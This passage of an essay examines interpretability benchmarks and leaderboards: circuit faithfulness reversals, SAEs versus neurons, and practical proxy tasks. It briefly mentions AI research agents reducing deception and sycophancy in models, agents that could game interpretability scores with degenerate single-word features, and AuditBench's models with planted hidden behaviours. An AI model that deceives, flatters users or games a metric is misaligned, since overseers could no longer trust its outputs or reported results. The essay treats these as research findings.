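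In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits. They took circuits that people had already worked out and made versions with some connections swapped for others, without changing the circuits' size. They scored each version's faithfulness on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full network on 100 other prompts. They also compared pairs of circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. In 13–24% of these pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness agreed with the full network less often.

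Some of these reversals may not be mistakes. The main faithfulness score compares the probabilities of all possible answers:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the network's probability for an answer and q is the circuit's, and a lower D is better. Suppose the network gives Mary 51% and John 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has a D of 0.001 and the wrong answer. A circuit that gives 90% and 10% has a D of 0.49 and the right answer. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is the better explanation.

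Many of the differences were also tiny. Geng and colleagues compared the original Mary and John circuit with altered versions, using activations from other prompts as replacements. The average loss from trusting the score was 0.33 percentage points, or one answer in 300, given 100 prompts with three sets of replacements for each.

The losses were much too large to ignore when the replacement values were zeros. In one task, the model completes a span of years, and the end has to come after the start. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 53% of pairs of altered circuits, and the circuit with the higher score was on average 26 points less accurate.

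Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced activations were disrupting the parts that remained. They picked 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the network's normal activations, which put 96 of the pairs in the right order. Because they chose the cases, the result doesn't show how many reversals have this cause, but it is good evidence that the cause is real. Their check on answers also ran each circuit with replaced activations, so it may share some of this distortion.

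If the wrong circuit scores higher than the right one, a better search method won't help, because an entrant who found the right circuit would rank lower by submitting it.

A faithfulness ranking can also miss a real improvement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines the refined attribution method that had the best average results in *MIB*. Given different samples of the same kind of sentence, the method finds noticeably different circuits. To measure this, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and computed the overlap between each pair of circuits:

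overlap = connections in both / connections in either

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. CEAP, a variant of the method, found circuits that varied less from sample to sample and were about equally faithful. The two methods would roughly tie on a faithfulness leaderboard, but anyone who wants to build on a circuit should prefer the steadier one.

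### Whether features are the right thing to rank

Researchers developed SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026 several groups questioned whether this makes neurons unreadable. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

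In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Much of that evidence came from the vision network InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data but later design improvements. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in a language model are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

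Work at Anthropic suggests that the usual test is wrong to focus on what activates a neuron instead of what the neuron adds to the model's activations. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how active it is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

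Automated interpretability scores depend on what activates a unit, so a neuron with varied triggers but one consistent effect could score badly. A table that ranks only SAEs, like SAEBench's, can't show whether any of them improves on neurons. *MIB* let entrants choose the unit, and plain neurons did better than SAEs.

The neuron results are still in dispute. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the active parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest. Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, a full explanation of one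 prediction could still be too long for anyone to follow.

The dispute matters for leaderboards because their designers have to settle on what to rank. A popular SAE leaderboard in 2025 would have drawn researchers into building better SAEs when it may have been more useful to ask whether to use them.

### The case for ranking methods

One argument for benchmarks is that a researcher who chooses the examples can nearly always find some that make an interpretability method look good. This is much harder when someone else has planted a flaw for the method to find. Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and colleagues wanted interpretability tools that engineers could use in practice. *Toward Transparent AI*, their 2023 survey, called for more work on diagnosis, debugging, adversaries and benchmarking.

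Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* so that researchers could tell whether a new method is a real improvement. They became more confident that the field had made progress, because newer methods for finding circuits and variables clearly beat simple alternatives on their tests. Without a common test, researchers would have had to rely on the inventors' own claims about each method.

Barez and colleagues list similar complaints in their 2026 survey. Researchers pick favourable examples, leave out simple comparisons and reward explanations that are persuasive instead of accurate. The survey describes standard tests as necessary if interpretability is to become "a cumulative scientific discipline". It proposes five things to measure:

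- whether a component's importance score matches the effect of changing it
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the result survives a new random start or a rephrased prompt
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether the explanation helps people.

Researchers would have to report all five, including the unflattering ones. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that this could be too expensive for large studies and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

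The studies of misleading scores partly support this side. Korznikov and colleagues could test so many claims about SAEs at once because most researchers used the same few measures. If every group had used its own measures, a fault in one would have been little evidence of faults in the others. As with Brain-Score, though, this supports shared tests and not necessarily a public ranking.

It is also too early to tell what benefits or distortions a popular leaderboard would bring, since only four teams entered the 2025 contest based on *MIB*.

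### The case for practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety, picks a measurable "proxy task" to stand in for that problem, and tries the simplest method first.

The team's own experience was part of the reason. Earlier in 2025 it had tried using SAEs to detect harmful requests, found that simple classifiers did better, and cut back its work on SAEs. None of the usual SAE scores would have revealed the classifiers' advantage, because they don't include a comparison with simple classifiers.

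Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons in this way. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These results are easy to act on, since someone with labelled examples should probably train a classifier and someone without them could try neurons.

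Practical tasks can also reward the wrong thing, because a method can succeed at them without explaining anything. In AuditBench, the tools that did best did not use the model's internals. That is fine if the aim is to find hidden behaviours today. But a correct account of how a model adds numbers would score zero on detecting harmful requests, even though researchers might need it to understand a later failure.

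A method may also succeed by a shortcut. Some recent tools are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in words. Barez and colleagues warn that such a tool may reconstruct the original text and then guess the answer from it. They cite studies that found this problem severe and common. The tool's answers could all be correct without revealing anything beyond what the user typed.

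The most direct test of an explanation is whether it helps a person predict what the model will do:

benefit = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time on their own and 70% of the time with the explanation, the benefit is 10 percentage points. A fluent but false explanation should score zero or less. This test is expensive because every new entry needs a new group of people. Explanations that help a specialist may also confuse everyone else.

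### AI agents as entrants

The next entrants may be AI systems, which can try far more ideas than a person. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

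Interpretability scores can be measured in the same way, so agents could probably raise them too. Luck is the smaller part of the danger. The best of 10,000 equally good entries will score 3.9 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 2.3 for the best of 60, and fresh test data would remove the excess.

Systematic faults are more worrying. An agent that tries 10,000 SAE designs to raise the automated interpretability score could easily end up with features that each respond to a single word, since those are easy to describe. Testing on fresh text wouldn't reveal the problem, because these features would score well there too.

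AI systems are also poor at noticing when a line of research isn't worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done barely better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, they did no better than chance.

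For now, agents seem much better at raising a score than at judging whether it is the right one to raise. People would have to check the scoring rule, and do so faster than they do now.

### Design choices that limit the distortion

Private tests are the usual defence against tuning, but on an interpretability leaderboard, hiding the network would do more than hiding the prompts. Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness and answers on separate prompts and still found reversals, so keeping the prompts secret wouldn't have helped. Organisers could train new networks with planted circuits or behaviours for each round, run the entrants' code on them, and publish the answers afterwards. InterpBench includes 86 such networks and AuditBench includes 56, so a regular supply is realistic. Entrants could learn to detect the side effects of planting, so organisers would have reason to vary how they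 do it.

Simple baselines have the best evidence behind them, and they take little compute. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. A leaderboard could show every score as a gain over the strongest baseline. On automated interpretability, a trained SAE scored 0.90, which is 0.40 above guessing but only 0.03 above the SAE with a nearly random table.

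But the baseline has to be hard to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. A random set will contain few of the connections that matter, so this test rules out only very bad circuits. The slightly altered circuits that Geng and colleagues used are a tougher comparison. For features, Barez and colleagues suggest comparing with single neurons, random directions, principal components and, where labels exist, trained classifiers.

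Circuit leaderboards should also score each entry under more than one kind of replacement. In the task about years, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 4% of pairs when the replacements were activations from other prompts, 6% with averages and 53% with zeros. An entry that ranks high under only one of these probably owes its place to the procedure. Organisers could also add a column for the overlap between circuits from different samples, which would give credit to methods like CEAP.

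A prize for breaking a method or a scoring rule would give people a reason to look for such faults before entrants exploit them. There is little evidence for this. The nearest precedent is Brain-Score's 2024 contest for benchmarks that models fail, where a benchmark could have won because its data were noisy. An interpretability contest could avoid that problem by asking for a high score on an answer everyone knows is wrong. The SAEs with random parts would have been a good entry, and so would features from a random network. Researchers found both without a prize, but only after many groups had relied on the scores.

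Practical tasks work best as a separate column in a leaderboard that also includes tools that ignore the model's internals. *AxBench* included prompting and AuditBench included ordinary chat, and both comparisons changed what readers would conclude about SAEs. Averaging the practical result with faithfulness would hide the most important cases, such as a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour but doesn't help anyone predict it, or a steering method that works, but not for the reasons its inventors think.
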